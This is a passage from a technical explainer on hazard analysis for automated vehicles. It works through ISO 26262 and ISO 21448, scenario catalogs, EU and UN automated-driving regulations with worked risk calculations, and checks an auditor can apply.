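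- A validation target, which is a test result that would show that the vehicle meets the criterion. An example is a certain number of hours of driving without the hazardous behavior.

Foreseeable misuse can enter the analysis either in the search for causes or in the severity and controllability ratings. If a driver switches on a motorway system in a city, it may miss a stop sign, so this misuse is a possible triggering condition and belongs in the search for causes. A passenger who unbuckles a seat belt in a moving automated car can't make the car drive dangerously, but may be hurt more badly in a crash, so this misuse belongs in the ratings.

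### One catalog entry under both standards

The hypothetical emergency braking from the beginning can illustrate the difference. A car traveling at 130 km/h on a dry motorway brakes fully for no reason, with another car 20 meters behind it.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fault in the brake controller | The system mistakes an overhead sign for a vehicle |
| Evaluation | S3, E3, C3 | Severe and hard to control, so it needs an acceptance criterion |
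| Result | ASIL C | A limit on how often the car may brake for a sign |
| Main evidence | Development to ASIL C | Tests with signs, and driving to find unknown triggers |

Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one injury from this cause in 10 million hours. Another car is this close for 5% of the time, 80% of such drivers crash, and half of the crashes injure someone. The permitted rate of false braking is then

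10⁻⁷ / (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or once in 200,000 hours. If the car passes four overhead signs an hour, it may brake for one sign in 800,000. To show this by driving alone, with 95% confidence, the team would need about 600,000 hours without a single case.

The 5% may be too low, because overhead signs are common near junctions, where traffic is often dense. If another car is close behind 15% of the time when the automated car passes a sign, the limit becomes once in 600,000 hours. For this analysis, the team needs the exposure at the places where the trigger occurs, not the average for all driving.

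The example also shows that a team can merge scenes only so far. The team can ignore the sign in the HARA but has to find it under ISO 21448, so a catalog that serves both standards must keep it.

### Safety cases and scenario-based evaluation

A safety case brings these separate analyses together. ISO/TS 5083 defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe for a particular automated driving feature in a particular environment. The published edition, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, covers Levels 3 and 4 and includes the choice of risk acceptance criteria in the safety strategy. One example solution in ISO's 2024 draft is to validate the vehicle by calculating its collision rates, which comes close to the limits that Warg and colleagues propose. A HARA can provide the safety case's evidence about faults, but it can't support the claim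 of safety by itself.

ISO 34502 provides a process for evaluating an automated vehicle with scenarios on motorways and similar roads. Engineers look for scenarios by asking what could make driving difficult: poor conditions for the sensors, the behavior of other traffic, or disturbances to the vehicle's own motion, such as a slippery road. The vehicle should avoid the crashes that a competent and careful driver could foresee and prevent. These scenarios are useful in a HARA's catalog, but many describe a vehicle that is working correctly in a difficult situation. The analyst still has to add the malfunction, which may be most dangerous when driving is otherwise easy.

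UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and contains long lists of hazards, road conditions and possible mistakes that the developer has to consider. If an item doesn't apply, the developer may have to explain why. The standard sets no maximum accident rate and doesn't prescribe a particular hazard analysis. Its lists are useful for checking a scenario catalog for missing entries because they were written independently of the developer's team.

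### The EU regulation

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the binding rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk both when something fails ("functional safety") and when nothing does ("operational safety"). A HARA is a sensible way to provide part of the evidence, but the section with this requirement doesn't prescribe ISO 26262 or an ASIL, and it doesn't make a HARA a condition of approval.

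The regulation requires something close to a scenario catalog. It lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic, crossing pedestrians and toll stations, and the manufacturer uses those relevant to the vehicle's domain. The manufacturer also has to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures, and document how it did so. It may start from data or from a systematic search for hazardous events by experts. Parameter values should not be limited to those already recorded.

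Some of the listed scenarios have exact limits. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the speed difference, β is the automated vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time it then needs to reach full braking. Time to collision is how long the vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. For most vehicles, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. A shuttle with standing passengers brakes more gently, at 2.4 m/s², and its limit is 3.63 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

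The same formula can define a group of scenes for a HARA. If a fault limits braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 2.33 seconds instead of 1.64. The group consists of cut-ins that leave the vehicle between 1.64 and 2.33 seconds, because in these the fault causes a crash that a working vehicle would avoid. The worst of them ends in an impact at about 35 km/h, which helps the team choose a severity class.

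*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) added a separate list of tests for valet parking so that manufacturers could sell vehicles with this function in unlimited numbers, instead of registering at most 1,500 per type a year. Testers place the smallest road user that the vehicle is supposed to detect in up to eight positions, five of them on or just beyond a ramp. The aFAS database had no feature for slopes, so a catalog built from the same features could not represent these five tests.

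### One death in ten million hours

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria and sets no fixed limit. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a value that could be suitable when a system first comes to market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

At a rate of one death per 10 million hours of driving, 1,000 taxis that each drive 4,000 hours a year would cause one death every two and a half years. Confirming that rate by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or seven and a half years for the same fleet.

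A total for all scenarios can also hide a serious problem in one of them. The hypothetical vans in *Risk Management Core* caused 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at Berlin crosswalks, slightly above the suggested limit. If each van had two near misses a year instead of three, the rate would fall to about 0.83 × 10⁻⁷. The vans would then meet the limit if they caused no other deaths, although they would still be about 180 times as dangerous as human drivers at crosswalks.

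The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk offers some protection against this because it compares the vehicle's overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. ISO's definition is much vaguer and refers to what society considers unacceptable in a given context. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more concrete: setting metrics and checklists, or defining safety and risk precisely. The EU regulation does some of both, but "comparable situations" is still open to interpretation. A manufacturer might compare all city driving, while an authority might want a separate comparison for crosswalks.

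The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on scenarios and acceptance criteria, with an appendix on safety targets. Approval also involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, and the authority runs targeted tests to check that the manufacturer has built what the documents describe.

### The United Nations regulation

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States.

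Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the global regulation bound developers directly in early December 2026. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, Regulation No. 185 takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. That would be at the end of January 2027. The global regulation works through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, but may conclude that it can't adopt it.

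Both texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers' safety processes must be audited.

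The law firm Shoosmiths explains in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that the standard for comparison is a competent and careful human driver. The vehicle has to respond appropriately to normal, critical and failure scenarios. The EU regulation divides scenarios the same way, so a developer can use one catalog for both. A HARA contributes most to the failure scenarios, because it shows in which scenes a failure does the most harm.

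GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Regulation No. 185 mentions neither ISO 26262 nor a particular method of hazard analysis. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on Level 3 lane keeping, requires the authority's assessors to be competent in ISO 26262. The UN working party is preparing a guidance document with examples of how to apply the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the draft was due for further changes before the group's September session.

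### What an auditor can check

In the 2018 edition, ISO lists verification as the last step of the HARA. No auditor can repeat thousands of ratings, but a few well-chosen checks can uncover errors that affect many entries.

The documents differ in how they define a scene. In ISO 21448, a scene can include the state of the vehicle, such as its tire pressure or a failed part. If a catalog follows this definition, pairing one of its scenes with a malfunction may combine two failures unnoticed. The European Commission defines a scenario as a "sequence or combination of situations", which could mean a snapshot or a sequence. An auditor can ask which meaning the team used, then look in the catalog for each relevant scenario from the EU's minimum list.

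For merged scenes, the auditor should ask for the reason behind each rule and test scenes at the edges of the group, where the reason is most likely to fail. In the cut-in example with weak brakes, these would be scenes just inside and just outside the range from 1.64 to 2.33 seconds. Each rule should also state the malfunction it applies to.

If the scenes in a catalog don't overlap, their shares of operating time should add up to 100%. If the total is 94%, the vehicle spends 6% of its time in scenes that are not in the catalog. That share falls in exposure class E3, so a single overlooked hazard there could need ASIL C. The auditor should check the total, where the exposure figures came from, which hours they refer to and which version of the vehicle's software was in use.

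The record of exclusions has to account for every combination the team removed. In the aFAS project, an auditor would ask about the 681 removed combinations that the published filters do not explain.

Recording that a scene is "outside the operational design domain" is not enough to justify removing it from the catalog. The EU regulation requires the vehicle to recognize when it reaches the edge of its domain and to stop safely, so the catalog still needs the scenes in which that happens.
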